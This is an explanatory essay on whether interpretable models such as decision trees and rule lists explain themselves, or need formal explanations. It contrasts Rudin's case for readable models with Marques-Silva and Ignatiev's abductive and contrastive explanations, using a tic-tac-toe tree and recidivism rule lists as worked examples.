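# Whether interpretable models still need a formal definition of explanation

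## Interpretable models and the question "why this prediction?"

An interpretable machine learning model is one whose form should let a person follow how it reaches a prediction. The standard example is a small decision tree, a branching chart of tests that anyone can apply to an input by hand. Hu, Rudin and Seltzer (2019), in *Optimal Sparse Decision Trees*, present a way to learn such trees so that people can replace black-box models in decisions about credit, medicine and criminal justice. "Interpretable" has no agreed formal definition. Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025), in *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, report a general acceptance that a rigorous one is "elusive at best", though models with this label are used throughout high-risk fields.

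A person who traces a decision tree from top to bottom can report every test along the way, but some of those tests may have made no difference to the prediction. *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2022) discusses a small published tree that predicts whether someone will read or skip a message. The tree first tests the message's length and predicts "skips" if it is long. If the message is short and opens a new thread, the tree predicts "reads". If it is a short follow-up, the tree lastly tests whether the reader knows the author, and predicts "reads" if so and "skips" if not.

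Someone tracing the tree for a short follow-up from a known author would say that it predicts "reads" because the message is short, is a follow-up and comes from a known author. But being a follow-up didn't affect the prediction, since the tree would also have predicted "reads", one test sooner, if the same message had opened a new thread.

### Classifiers and feature space

A feature is one recorded property of an input, and its domain is the set of values it may take. For example, message length has the domain {long, short}, and the domain of a person's age might be the whole numbers from 18 to 96. For m features with domains D1, D2, …, Dm, the feature space is the product D1 × D2 × … × Dm, which contains every combination of allowed values, including those never seen in practice. The message tree has three features with two values each, so its feature space has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 points.

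A class is one of a finite set of possible predictions, here "reads" and "skips". A classifier is a function that maps each point of feature space to exactly one class. This definition doesn't depend on how the classifier works internally, so a tree and a neural network that agree on every input are the same classifier. An instance is an input together with the class that the classifier predicts for it, which may not be the true class.

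A condition on a single feature, such as "length = short" or "age between 18 and 25", is a literal.

### Decision trees, lists and sets

A decision tree starts at a root node. Each inner node tests a feature, each branch leaving the node carries a literal, and each leaf carries a class. The branches at a node divide the feature's domain without overlap, so an input can follow only one of them. An input's route from root to leaf is its path, and any input that satisfies all the literals on a path gets the class at the end of it.

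This description assumes that every input follows exactly one path and that every path has at least one input that follows it. These assumptions usually go unstated, and they can fail in practice. Izza and colleagues point to recent learning tools that can produce paths with contradictory literals, and to well-known published trees with dead ends, where some inputs match no path.

A decision list is a sequence of if-then rules, read in order, with the first rule that applies giving the prediction. A default at the end catches whatever is left. The message tree turns into this list:

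```
IF length = long            THEN skips
ELSE IF thread = new        THEN reads
ELSE IF author = known      THEN reads
ELSE                             skips
```

A rule's meaning depends partly on its position in the order. The second rule mentions only the thread, but it applies only to messages that the first rule did not match, so its full condition is "new and not long".

A decision set drops the order. Each rule stands alone, and one can read it without looking at the others, which sounds like an advantage until the rules meet the whole feature space. Consider these three:

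```
IF length = short AND author = known   THEN reads
IF thread = new                        THEN reads
IF length = long                       THEN skips
```

A short message from a known author in a new thread triggers the first two rules, which is harmless because they agree. Siala and colleagues call this positive overlap. A long message in a new thread triggers the last two rules, which disagree. This is negative overlap, and the set needs a tie-breaking strategy to give an answer. A short follow-up from an unknown author triggers no rule, so the set also needs a default. Without these repairs, a decision set is not a classifier in the sense above, because some inputs have two classes or none. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2023), in *No silver bullet*, knew of no rigorous method that guarantees a decision set free of both faults, so they concentrated on trees and lists.

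A tree can also be treated as a decision set with one rule per path, where exactly one rule applies to each input.

### The WHY and WHYNOT questions

Marques-Silva and Ignatiev express the demand for an explanation as two questions that apply to any classifier. Given an instance, the WHY question is why the model predicted this class, and the WHYNOT question is why it did not predict another. One can also read the WHYNOT question as a request for a change to the input that would alter the prediction. For the short follow-up from a known author, one WHYNOT answer is that the tree would have predicted "skips" if the author had been unknown. Another is that it would have predicted "skips" if the message had been long. An applicant rejected by a credit model may well care more about the WHYNOT question than the WHY question.

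The obvious way to explain why a decision tree made a prediction is to list all the literals on the path that the input follows. This list is called a path explanation.

Both questions concern the model's prediction, not the world the data came from. In *Explaining Explanations*, Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018) ask of neural networks, "Why does this particular input lead to that particular output?", and compare an answer to an account of how a program ran. They list "why-should" questions separately. Why a model predicts that a borrower will default is a different question from whether it should predict that or whether the borrower will default, so a WHY answer can be correct even when the model is wrong about borrowers.

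### A tree for tic-tac-toe endgames

The tree that serves as the running example from here on has five features, each with the values 0 and 1, and two classes, also 0 and 1:

```
x1 = 1: predict 1
x1 = 0: test x2
    x2 = 1: test x4
        x4 = 1: predict 1
        x4 = 0: predict the value of x5
    x2 = 0: test x3
        x3 = 0: predict 0
        x3 = 1: test x4
            x4 = 1: predict 1
            x4 = 0: predict the value of x5
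```

"Predict the value of x5" is short for one more test with two leaves, which brings the tree to eight leaves. Izza and colleagues adapted the tree from one published by Hu and colleagues. The original is a fair example because Hu and colleagues used an algorithm that penalizes useless splits. It looks for the tree that minimizes the share of training examples classified wrongly plus a fixed penalty for each leaf.

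The training data are the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Tic-Tac-Toe Endgame* dataset, which lists all 958 boards on which a game can end if x moves first. The task is to tell whether x has won. The tree uses five of the nine squares: the centre (x1), top-left corner (x2), bottom-right corner (x3), bottom-left corner (x4) and top-right corner (x5). Each variable is 1 if x holds the square and 0 if the square is empty or holds an o. Class 1 means a predicted win for x.

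The whole tree computes one short formula:

x1 or ((x2 or x3) and (x4 or x5))

Each inner bracket contains the two opposite corners of one diagonal, so the tree predicts a win for x if x holds the centre or two corners on the same side of the board.

That is a rule of thumb, and it can be wrong. Suppose x holds the top-right, bottom-right and top-middle squares while o fills the middle row. Here o has won, but the tree predicts a win for x because x holds both right-hand corners. That reason still answers the WHY question, although it has nothing to do with who won.

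*Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* supplies a case where the gap is wider.

That paper (2026) considers points in a plane whose two classes lie on either side of the line y = x. A tree that tests one coordinate at a time can learn the boundary only by breaking it into many small if-then rules. Each path correctly records how the tree reached its prediction, but no path includes the simple comparison of x with y that a person would want.

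### Which of the five tests mattered

For the board just described, the input is (0,0,1,0,1). The tree tests all five features in order, from x1 to x5, and predicts 1. The path explanation is therefore "x1 = 0, x2 = 0, x3 = 1, x4 = 0 and x5 = 1". In terms of the board, the tree predicts a win for x because x lacks the centre, lacks the top-left corner, holds the bottom-right, lacks the bottom-left and holds the top-right. The three squares that x lacks sound more like reasons against predicting a win.

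One can check whether they matter by keeping x3 = 1 and x5 = 1 and trying every combination of the other three features, as Marques-Silva and Ignatiev do:

| x1 | x2 | x4 | Features tested on the path | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | x1, x2, x3, x4, x5 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | x1, x2, x3, x4 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | x1, x2, x4, x5 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | x1, x2, x4 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | x1 | 1 |
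| 1 | 0 | 1 | x1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | x1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | x1 | 1 |

A set of features is sufficient for a prediction if holding those features at their given values fixes the class, whatever values the other features take. The set {x3, x5} is sufficient here because the prediction stays the same however the other three features vary. The set of all five features is also sufficient, so the path explanation is correct, but it includes three features that aren't needed.

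A sufficient set is irreducible if dropping any one member would leave a set that is no longer sufficient. Without x3, the set {x3, x5} would allow the input (0,0,0,0,1), and the tree predicts 0 for it. Without x5, it would allow (0,0,1,0,0), and the tree again predicts 0. So {x3, x5} is irreducible, but three of the five literals in the path explanation can be removed and the rest will still be sufficient. The same two inputs show that removing either right-hand corner would have changed the prediction, which answers the WHYNOT question.

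The eight inputs in the table end at five different leaves, which are all the leaves that predict 1. A reader who follows only the original input's path therefore never sees the evidence that two features are enough. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev think most people would fail to find the shorter answer by inspecting the tree, but they did not test this on readers. Someone who had already worked out the formula would find it quickly.

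Idle literals can also seem relevant. For (0,0,1,0,0) the tree predicts 0, and the path again tests all five features. The irreducible answer is x1 = 0, x4 = 0 and x5 = 0. The literal x2 = 0, which means that x lacks the top-left corner, seems a fair reason for not predicting a win, but the tree would still have predicted 0 with x2 = 1.

An irreducible set of features can be larger than the smallest sufficient set. If x holds all five squares, {x2, x4} is sufficient and neither feature can be removed, but x1 = 1 is sufficient alone. In this case the path tests only x1, so reading the explanation off the path also gives the shortest one.

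Researchers disagree about how to answer the question "why this prediction?" One view is that the model is its own explanation. *Explanation Beyond Intuition* (2025), for example, accepts each path through a decision tree, written as an if-then statement, as the explanation of the predictions it leads to. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev argue that even interpretable models need a formal definition of explanation and a procedure for computing explanations that satisfy it. Another view is that an explanation depends on who asks and why. Gilpin and colleagues say that whether a description succeeds depends on what its user knows and can understand.

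## The view that an interpretable model is its own explanation

In the late 1970s the statistician Leo Breiman studied why criminal cases took so long to get through American state courts. He grew a large decision tree on court records from Colorado, then showed and explained it to the state's assembled judges. One node split off District N, where cases took longer than elsewhere. Breiman didn't comment on the split, but on his way out he overheard a judge say to a colleague, "I knew those guys in District N were dragging their feet."

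Breiman (2001) tells this story in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* to support his claim that "On interpretability, trees rate an A+," but he doesn't define interpretability. The judge drew a conclusion about some colleagues from one node, and did not ask why the tree predicted a long delay for a particular defendant. Still, the story shows why people like trees, since a roomful of judges could look at a model and connect it to what they already knew.

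In the same passage, Breiman gave trees a B for prediction. He compared single trees with random forests, which take a vote among many trees, and the forests made fewer errors on all ten of his datasets. The error rate fell from 12.4% to 3.4% on a letter-recognition dataset, but only from 25.3% to 24.2% on a diabetes dataset. He graded forests A+ for prediction and F for interpretability. He advised aiming for accuracy first and trying to understand the predictor afterwards.

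### Rudin's case against second models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks this is the wrong order when a decision can deprive people of their health or liberty. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) defines a black box as a model that is either too complicated for anyone to comprehend or a trade secret. People usually explain a black box by fitting a second, simpler model that reproduces most of its behaviour, and reading that model instead.

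If a second model built to explain a black box agreed with it on every input, one could throw the black box away and predict with the second model. So if there is any reason to keep the black box, the second model must be wrong about it somewhere in feature space. If the two agree on 90% of inputs, a tenth of the explanations are wrong, and Rudin concludes that one can't trust any of them. One could partly get around this by running both models on the input in question and discarding the explanation if they disagree. Her next point, that two models can make the same prediction from different features, is harder to get around.

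Rudin's example is a model that predicts whether someone will be arrested again after release. It uses age and criminal history but not race. Both features are correlated with race, so a second model could imitate the predictions fairly well with a rule about race. A defendant would then hear that race was the reason. Rudin suspects that something like this happened with COMPAS, a proprietary risk score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. The news organization ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that the linear model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of the same.

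A model that people can read needs no second model to explain it. Rudin writes that interpretable models "provide their own explanations, which are faithful to what the model actually computes". In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) state as a principle that high-stakes decisions should use such models wherever possible, rather than black boxes with explanations attached. They add that sparse trees do not need SHAP or LIME, two popular tools that estimate how much each feature contributed to a prediction, because "we know exactly what variables are being used and how they are used". *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) likewise says that interpretable models "provide the reasoning process for each prediction".

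Rudin's dilemma works well against explanations that are approximate copies of a model, but an explanation doesn't have to be a copy. For the tic-tac-toe tree, the statement "Holding x3 = 1 and x5 = 1 fixes the prediction" is exactly true, but it can't replace the tree because it covers only 8 of the 32 possible inputs. An explanation can therefore be correct without describing the whole model, and the dilemma gives no reason to reject such an explanation.

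### What a readable model costs in accuracy

If readable models predicted much worse than black boxes, few people would use them, however faithful their explanations. Rudin answers with a list that an algorithm called CORELS learned from data on Broward County, Florida. It predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years:

```
IF age 18–20 AND male                      THEN arrest
ELSE IF age 21–23 AND 2–3 prior offences   THEN arrest
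ELSE IF more than 3 prior offences         THEN arrest
ELSE                                            no arrest
```

COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, yet on the same county's data it has similar rates of true and false positives and negatives. The long questionnaire also makes mistakes more likely. If clerks independently mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of 130-entry questionnaires will contain at least one error.

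COMPAS is a weak comparison, though, because Rudin herself says that experts designed it by hand and that it would probably count as interpretable if its owner published it. The credit-scoring company FICO's 2018 competition is a better test. The organizers told entrants to build a black box that predicts credit default and then explain it. Rudin's team won a prize after instead entering an interpretable model that adds up separate contributions. She reports no difference in performance between the interpretable models and the explained black boxes.

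She explains such results with an idea from Breiman, who noticed that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which four witnesses give different accounts of one crime. Rudin argues that if the set of good models is large and varied, it probably includes a simple one. This was a hypothesis in 2018, but in AIhub's August 2026 interview *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*, she says that her group has since proved several results of this kind for noisy data, under very general conditions. When chance plays a large part in the outcome, as it does in loan defaults and arrests, the data can't support a complex model over a simple one.

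Rudin also replied to Breiman in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025). She disputes the B he gave decision trees for prediction, but not the A+ he gave them for interpretability. Breiman had graded CART, his own algorithm from 1984, and assumed that trees in general shared its weaknesses. CART picks its splits one at a time and never goes back to fix a bad one. On a standard benchmark called Monk 2, Rudin and colleagues show that a CART tree with 16 leaves gets 69% of test cases right, while an optimized tree with 9 leaves gets 73%. Breiman had heard a similar objection at the time from Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac and told him of a scorecard that slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 connection weights. Rudin thinks such results are the norm, though Breiman considered this one an exception.

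She limits the claim. The 2025 reply accepts that neural networks have proved better where outcomes are not noisy. For images, she favours networks that compare parts of a picture with stored examples, and in the AIhub interview she says that nobody knows yet what interpretability would mean for a large language model. For loans, arrests and many medical predictions, there is a strong case that a model can be readable with little loss of accuracy. That is a reason to use the three-rule list, but it doesn't establish that someone who reads the list will learn why it predicted an arrest.

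The Rashomon effect also complicates this view. INFORMS's *Amazing Things Come from Having Many Good Models* (2026), a report on Rudin's keynote that April, describes software that returns all the near-optimal trees for a dataset so that experts can pick one that makes sense to them. Two experts could pick different but equally accurate trees and find different reasons in them for the same prediction, and each expert's reasons would be true of the tree they picked.

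### What makes a model readable

Rudin and colleagues define an interpretable model as one that obeys domain-specific constraints that make it easier for people to understand. For tabular data, the main constraint is usually sparsity, which means few leaves, rules or terms. They cite the psychologist George Miller's estimate that people can handle only 7 ± 2 items at once. Sparsity also makes it easier to catch typing errors and to work out how a change to one input would affect the prediction. If a learning algorithm penalizes a tree by 0.01 per leaf, it adds another leaf only if that leaf cuts the training error by at least one percentage point.

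Interpretability depends on more than sparsity. Rudin counts Hoadley's credit models as interpretable, although they used between 27 and 36 characteristics, far beyond Miller's limit. This is understandable, since a reader can take a scorecard one line at a time, but being readable line by line is different from being small enough to take in at once.

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, gives these virtues separate names. A model has simulatability if a person can take an input and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the prediction. The tic-tac-toe tree easily meets this definition. Lipton points out that one could measure simulatability by the size of the whole model or by the work that one prediction takes, and that for trees the two measures can differ greatly. If every path in a tree has ten yes-or-no tests, the tree has 1,024 leaves.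 A person could follow a single input through it in about a minute but couldn't hold the whole tree in mind.

Decomposability means each part of the model makes sense by itself, as when a node stands for "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". A long scorecard can have this property without being simulatable. Lipton warns that the parts can still mislead. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes features for old age, infancy and weak immunity.

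Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure, not the finished model. For example, one can prove that training a linear model will converge to a unique solution. A person can follow a decision tree without knowing why training produced that tree. When Breiman removed a random 2–3% of his training data, he could get a quite different tree with almost the same test error. Rudin sees this as an advantage because experts can choose between models that perform about equally well.

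Lipton concludes that trees, rule lists and linear models are not intrinsically interpretable, since a deep enough tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network. "Interpretable" covers several properties, so anyone who uses the word should say which one they mean. In *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!* (2017), Lipton complains that papers often claim interpretability without defining it. He considers a linear model interpretable in the sense of being simple, but not in the sense of explaining what in the world its predictions depend on. *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026), on models for lending decisions, warns that lists, trees and additive models can become hard to read as they grow, even though their structure is transparent.

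Rudin could accept nearly all of this. She too wants small models and denies that one definition will fit every domain. But Lipton's warning does challenge the step from "interpretable" to "provides its own explanation". A model could have all three of his properties, and a reader might still not know which of its calculations made a difference to a given prediction.

### Three families of models

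What someone reads off a model also depends on the kind of model. Guidotti, Cinquini and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models*, sort interpretable models into three families. For each, they separate the size of the whole model from the size of the explanation for one prediction:

| Family | Example | Explanation of one prediction | Size of that explanation | Size of the model |
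|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature-based | Logistic regression | Each feature's contribution to a sum | Coefficients that influence the prediction | Number and magnitude of all coefficients |
| Rule-based | Decision tree | The rule or path that applies | Conditions in that rule or path | Number of rules, depth and branching |
| Instance-based | Nearest neighbours | Similar earlier cases | Cases retrieved | Cases stored |

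Guidotti and colleagues use a running example of an invented dataset for diagnosing Covid-19 from lung capacity and exhaled carbon monoxide. In the logistic regression, a feature's contribution is its weight multiplied by the patient's value. The nearest-neighbour model finds the five most similar earlier patients, four without Covid and one with it, and predicts "no Covid" by majority. The decision tree tests whether a patient's carbon monoxide is at most 0.324 on a standardized scale, then whether lung capacity is at most −1.02, and predicts "no Covid" if both hold. Guidotti and colleagues consider this path through the tree to be the explanation.

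In all three families, the explanation lists what took part in the prediction, which may be more than the prediction needed. A feature can add to a sum without adding enough to change the class. The four-to-one vote would have had the same result even if one of the four had had Covid. A path can include unnecessary tests, like three of the five in the tic-tac-toe example.

### The function, the steps and the reasons

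Someone who reads a model may want to know its whole function (which class it assigns to every possible input), the steps by which it reached one prediction, or the reasons for that prediction, meaning the features that mattered to it.

The view that an interpretable model is its own explanation is strongest when explaining a prediction means showing the steps that led to it. Anyone can trace these steps in a decision tree or rule list, and they are exact, unlike an explanation from a second model that only approximates the first.

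A small interpretable model also serves well as an explanation of its whole function. A judge can see at once that the three-rule list ignores the seriousness of the current charge. COMPAS ignores it too, and Rudin thinks that many judges may not know this. But a reader can have the function on paper without grasping it. The tic-tac-toe tree computes "the centre, or two corners on the same side", which the reader has to work out because no node or path contains it. *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* (McTavish, Boner and colleagues, 2025), which Rudin co-wrote, notes that many trees can share one decision boundary and still evaluate inputs differently. "What the model actually computes" could therefore mean either the function or the steps used to evaluate it.

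The view is weakest when a reader wants the reasons for a prediction. For example, the first rule in the list applies to a 19-year-old man with five prior offences, so a reader would say the list predicts an arrest because he is male and aged 18 to 20. That is correct, and the rule needs both conditions. But his five offences would have been enough on their own, since the list predicts an arrest for anyone with more than three. If he hears only the first rule, he may wrongly expect the prediction to change when he turns 21.

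In an appendix, Rudin comes close to a definition of a reason. She imagines a lender whose model denies a loan if the applicant meets any one of a set of conditions:

```
(credit history too short AND at least 1 bad past trade)
OR (at least 4 bad past trades)
OR (at least 1 recent delinquency AND high share of delinquent trades)
```

Rudin says that even if the model had hundreds of such clauses, the lender would need to show an applicant only one that the applicant meets. That clause is "a defining reason" for the denial because it holds regardless of the rest of the applicant's credit history. This is the test for a sufficient set, so Rudin is already using the idea here that a formal definition would make precise.

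A clause that the applicant meets may still contain a condition that isn't needed for the denial. If she has a short history and five bad trades, the lender could show her the first clause, but the five bad trades alone are enough to deny her. And the method explains only denials. An approved applicant meets none of the clauses, so the reasons for approval have to rule out every one of them, perhaps hundreds. Rudin sets this problem aside by assuming that the lender doesn't need to justify approvals.

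A defender of the view could reply that anyone can find all these reasons by inspecting the model. This is fair for a small model. Three leaves of the tic-tac-toe tree predict 0, and an input can reach one of them only if x3 = 0 or x5 = 0. Someone who checks all three will know that x3 = 1 and x5 = 1 are enough for a prediction of 1. But a reader has to know to look beyond the input's own path, which already requires some idea of what counts as a reason. In the tree with 1,024 leaves, following one input would take only ten tests, while checking the leaves this way could involve hundreds of them.

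## The view that interpretable models must still be formally explained

Anyone who searches a decision tree for the reasons behind a prediction needs to know what counts as a reason. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev have a formal definition, and in *No silver bullet* they argue that people need it for decision trees and rule lists as well as for neural networks.

On their account, someone who asks why a model made a prediction wants a rule of the form "IF these features have these values, THEN the model predicts this class." The rule has to be correct on every input in feature space, not just those in the data. It should also contain no unnecessary conditions, a demand they base on Occam's razor. They also hold that people can't reliably find such rules by looking at a model, even one that everybody calls interpretable, and conclude that a program should find them.

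They also argue that the answer should be a rule about features, even when the reader already has the whole tree, because decision makers generally have no interest in a model's internal details. The answer should therefore leave out nodes, branches and the order of the tests.

### A test for comprehensible models

Marques-Silva and Ignatiev doubt that anyone will agree on a rigorous definition of "interpretable", so they define "comprehensible" instead. A model is comprehensible if a person can inspect it without automated help and rigorously answer a WHY question with a set of features that is sufficient for the prediction and irreducible. They reason that people should be able to do this if a model really is its own explanation. The definition doesn't specify who the person is, how long they may take, or how many predictions they must be able to explain.

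Rule lists show how hard the test can be. In a decision tree, the obvious reading is at least correct, because the literals on a path always fix the prediction. In a decision list, the obvious reading can be wrong. One of their examples has six features:

```
IF x1 = 1 AND x3 = 1                       THEN 1
ELSE IF x2 = 1 AND x4 = 1 AND x6 = 1       THEN 0
ELSE IF x1 = 0 AND x3 = 1                  THEN 1
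ELSE IF x4 = 1 AND x6 = 1                  THEN 0
ELSE IF x1 = 0 AND x3 = 0                  THEN 1
ELSE IF x6 = 1                             THEN 0
ELSE                                            1
```

For the input (0,1,0,1,0,1), the second rule is the first to apply, so the list predicts 0. A reader would naturally explain this by saying that x2, x4 and x6 are all 1, which doesn't guarantee the prediction, because if x1 and x3 were also 1, the first rule would apply and the list would predict 1. Adding x3 = 0 to the explanation fixes this by stopping the first rule from applying. Now x2 = 1 is unnecessary, because without it the fourth rule would give the same prediction. The irreducible explanation is therefore x3 = 0, x4 = 1 and x6 = 1.

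Adding x1 = 0 instead would also have repaired the answer, and in that case x2 = 1 has to stay. To get this right, a reader must check the rules before and after the one that applied. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev also measured the surplus conditions in readings of trained trees and lists, and proved that WHYNOT questions about lists are computationally hard.

### The formulas

Write κ for the classifier, F for feature space, v = (v1, …, vm) for the input and c for the class that the model predicts for it. A set S of features is sufficient if this formula holds:

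```
∀x ∈ F:  [xi = vi for every i in S]  →  κ(x) = c
```

In words, every input that agrees with v on the features in S gets the class c. An abductive explanation, or AXp, is a sufficient set that has no smaller sufficient set inside it:

```
AXp(S):  S is sufficient, and no S′ ⊊ S is sufficient
```

A contrastive explanation, or CXp, answers the WHYNOT question. Changing only the features in a set T can alter the prediction if this formula holds:

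```
∃x ∈ F:  [xi = vi for every i not in T]  ∧  κ(x) ≠ c
```

In words, some input gets a different class even though it agrees with v on every feature outside T. Such a set is a weak CXp, and it is a CXp if it has no smaller weak CXp inside it:

```
CXp(T):  T is a weak CXp, and no T′ ⊊ T is a weak CXp
```

Every feature in a CXp must change value, since otherwise a smaller set would have been enough. Any x that makes the formula true also shows which new values would change the prediction.

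For the tic-tac-toe input (0,0,1,0,1), the only AXp is {3,5}, where the numbers refer to features x3 and x5. The CXps are {3} and {5}, since losing either right-hand corner would end the predicted win. For (0,0,1,0,0), where the tree predicts 0, the only AXp is {1,4,5} and the CXps are {1}, {4} and {5}, since player x could gain a predicted win by taking the centre, the bottom-left corner or the top-right corner.

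### Testing one feature at a time

To show directly from the definition that a sufficient set of 20 features is an AXp, one would have to check that none of its more than one million proper subsets is sufficient. Monotonicity reduces this to 20 checks, one for the removal of each feature. Any superset of a sufficient set is also sufficient, because fixing more features only rules out inputs, and those that remain already had class c. So if removing a feature makes a set insufficient, every smaller subset without that feature is insufficient too.

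Monotonicity also gives a simple way to find an AXp, known as the deletion algorithm. The algorithm starts by holding every feature at its given value, which is always sufficient because it leaves only the input v. It then frees the features one by one, letting each take any value in its domain. If the features still held fix the prediction, the freed feature stays free. Otherwise, the algorithm holds it again. It never needs to retest a feature that had to stay, because the set of held features only shrinks afterwards.

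Here is the procedure for (0,0,1,0,1):

| Feature freed | Features still held | Can the prediction change? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | x2, x3, x4, x5 | No | Leave x1 free |
| x2 | x3, x4, x5 | No | Leave x2 free |
| x3 | x4, x5 | Yes, (0,0,0,0,1) gets 0 | Hold x3 |
| x4 | x3, x5 | No | Leave x4 free |
| x5 | x3 | Yes, (0,0,1,0,0) gets 0 | Hold x5 |

After five checks, the features x1, x2 and x4 are free and the procedure returns {3,5}.

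All of these checks can be done without listing inputs. In *Logic-Based Explainability*, Marques-Silva (2024) describes a shortcut for trees, which is to check whether the held values rule out every path to a different prediction. In the tic-tac-toe tree, x3 = 1 and x5 = 1 together rule out all three paths to class 0.

The order in which one frees the features can change the answer. Suppose x holds all four corners but not the centre, so the input is (0,1,1,1,1). Working from x1 to x5 gives {3,5}, while working from x5 to x1 gives {2,4}, and both sets are AXps. *New Polynomial Classes for Logic-Based Abduction* (2011) points out this dependence on order and credits the procedure to a 1990 paper by Selman and Levesque.

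The procedure also does not always find the smallest AXp. If x holds all five squares, freeing x1 first yields a pair of corners, while freeing x1 last yields x1 = 1 alone.

### How AXps and CXps determine each other

The four-corner input (0,1,1,1,1) also shows how AXps and CXps are related. Undoing the predicted win requires taking away both corners on a diagonal, so the CXps are {2,3} and {4,5}. To guarantee the win, x must keep at least one corner from each diagonal. Choosing one from each gives four AXps, which are {2,4} (the left side of the board), {2,5} (the top), {3,4} (the bottom) and {3,5} (the right side).

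A hitting set of a collection of sets is a set that shares at least one member with each of them. It is minimal if dropping any member would make it miss one of the sets. For any prediction, the AXps are the minimal hitting sets of the CXps, and vice versa.

To see why, suppose that a set S has no feature in common with some CXp. Changing the features in that CXp can then change the prediction while everything in S stays fixed, so S isn't sufficient. Conversely, if S isn't sufficient, some change to the features outside S alters the prediction, and the changed features must include a CXp that has no feature in S. The sufficient sets are therefore exactly those that contain at least one feature from every CXp, and the AXps are the minimal ones. The same argument works with AXps and CXps exchanged. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev trace this duality to Reiter's 1987 work on diagnosing faulty systems.

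A feature therefore belongs to some AXp if and only if it belongs to some CXp. In the four-corner example, the tree tests the centre square (x1) first, but x1 belongs to no AXp and no CXp, so the fact that x lacks the centre square is not part of any answer to either question.

Izza and colleagues list different sets for the same input, giving only {2,4} and {3,5} as AXps and including {2,5} among the CXps. But if x loses the top-left and top-right corners, it still holds both bottom corners, and the tree still predicts a win. Their two lists happen to be minimal hitting sets of each other, so a reader has to check them against the tree, not just against each other, to find the mistake.

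### Where the definitions came from

Logicians had the idea behind AXps long before anyone applied it to machine learning. An implicant of a formula is a conjunction of literals that guarantees the formula is true. It is a prime implicant if dropping any of its literals would stop it from being an implicant. The formula for the tic-tac-toe tree has five prime implicants: the centre alone, and the pair of corners on each of the four sides. The AXps of a predicted win are the prime implicants that the input satisfies. The input (0,0,1,0,1) satisfies one of them, and (0,1,1,1,1) satisfies four.

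*Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints* (2021) lists earlier uses of prime implicants. Engineers used them to simplify circuits and to find the smallest combinations of events that could make a system fail.

Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, applied prime implicants to probabilistic classifiers. Such a classifier estimates the probability of a class and outputs "yes" if the estimate passes a threshold. However it calculates the estimate, it computes a yes-or-no function of its features, which can be analysed with logic. Their running example is a classifier that decides university admission from four features: work experience, being a first-time applicant, passing the entrance exam and having good grades. A student with work experience and good grades is admitted regardless of the other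 two features. Shih and colleagues called a minimal set of feature values that guarantees the decision a prime-implicant explanation.

Later that year, in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018) extended the approach to any model that can be written as a set of constraints, and tried it on neural networks. Their program runs the deletion algorithm, using a solver to check for each feature whether any input with the held values gets a different class.

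They described this as abduction, reasoning from an observation to assumptions that would account for it. The prediction is the observation, the model is the background theory, and the input's feature values are the available assumptions. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) describes an explanation in these terms as a set of assumptions that is consistent with the theory and, together with it, entails the observation.

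At that point Ignatiev and colleagues did not think that interpretable models needed formal explanations. They wrote that for decision trees and decision sets, one could get explanations directly from the model. Two of them had changed their minds by the time of *On Explaining Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2020). Its simplest example is a tree for the function "x1 or x2" that tests x1 first. For the input (0,1), the path contains x1 = 0 and x2 = 1, but x2 = 1 alone guarantees the output 1. *No silver bullet* extended the argument from trees to rule lists.

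Darwiche and Hirth, in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (2020), worked on the same notion under the name "sufficient reason". *A unified logical framework for explanations in classifier systems* (2021) treats that term, "PI-explanation" and "AXp" as names for one thing. Darwiche and Hirth also defined the complete reason for a decision, which joins all its sufficient reasons with "or". For the four-corner input, the complete reason is

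(x2 and x4) or (x2 and x5) or (x3 and x4) or (x3 and x5)

which simplifies to

(x2 or x3) and (x4 or x5).

The first line lists the AXps, and each bracket in the second line contains a CXp. *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (2022) shows that this holds in general and calls the brackets necessary reasons.

### Rudin's objection to second models

Rudin's objection that a second model must be wrong somewhere does not apply to AXps, because the deletion algorithm builds no second model. It queries the classifier directly and frees a feature only if every input with the remaining fixed values gets the same class.

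AXps also avoid Rudin's harder objection, that a second model built to explain the first can use different features, such as race in place of age and criminal history. If a model ignores race, letting race vary can never change a prediction, so race can't appear in any AXp. But computing AXps requires the whole model. An outsider who sees only the scores from a trade secret such as COMPAS can't compute them, so her objection to secret models still applies.

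The two sides differ less than the title *No silver bullet* suggests. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev accept that there are good reasons to use interpretable models in high-risk settings, including that programs can explain these models efficiently. They deny only that people can find correct and irreducible explanations by inspecting the models.

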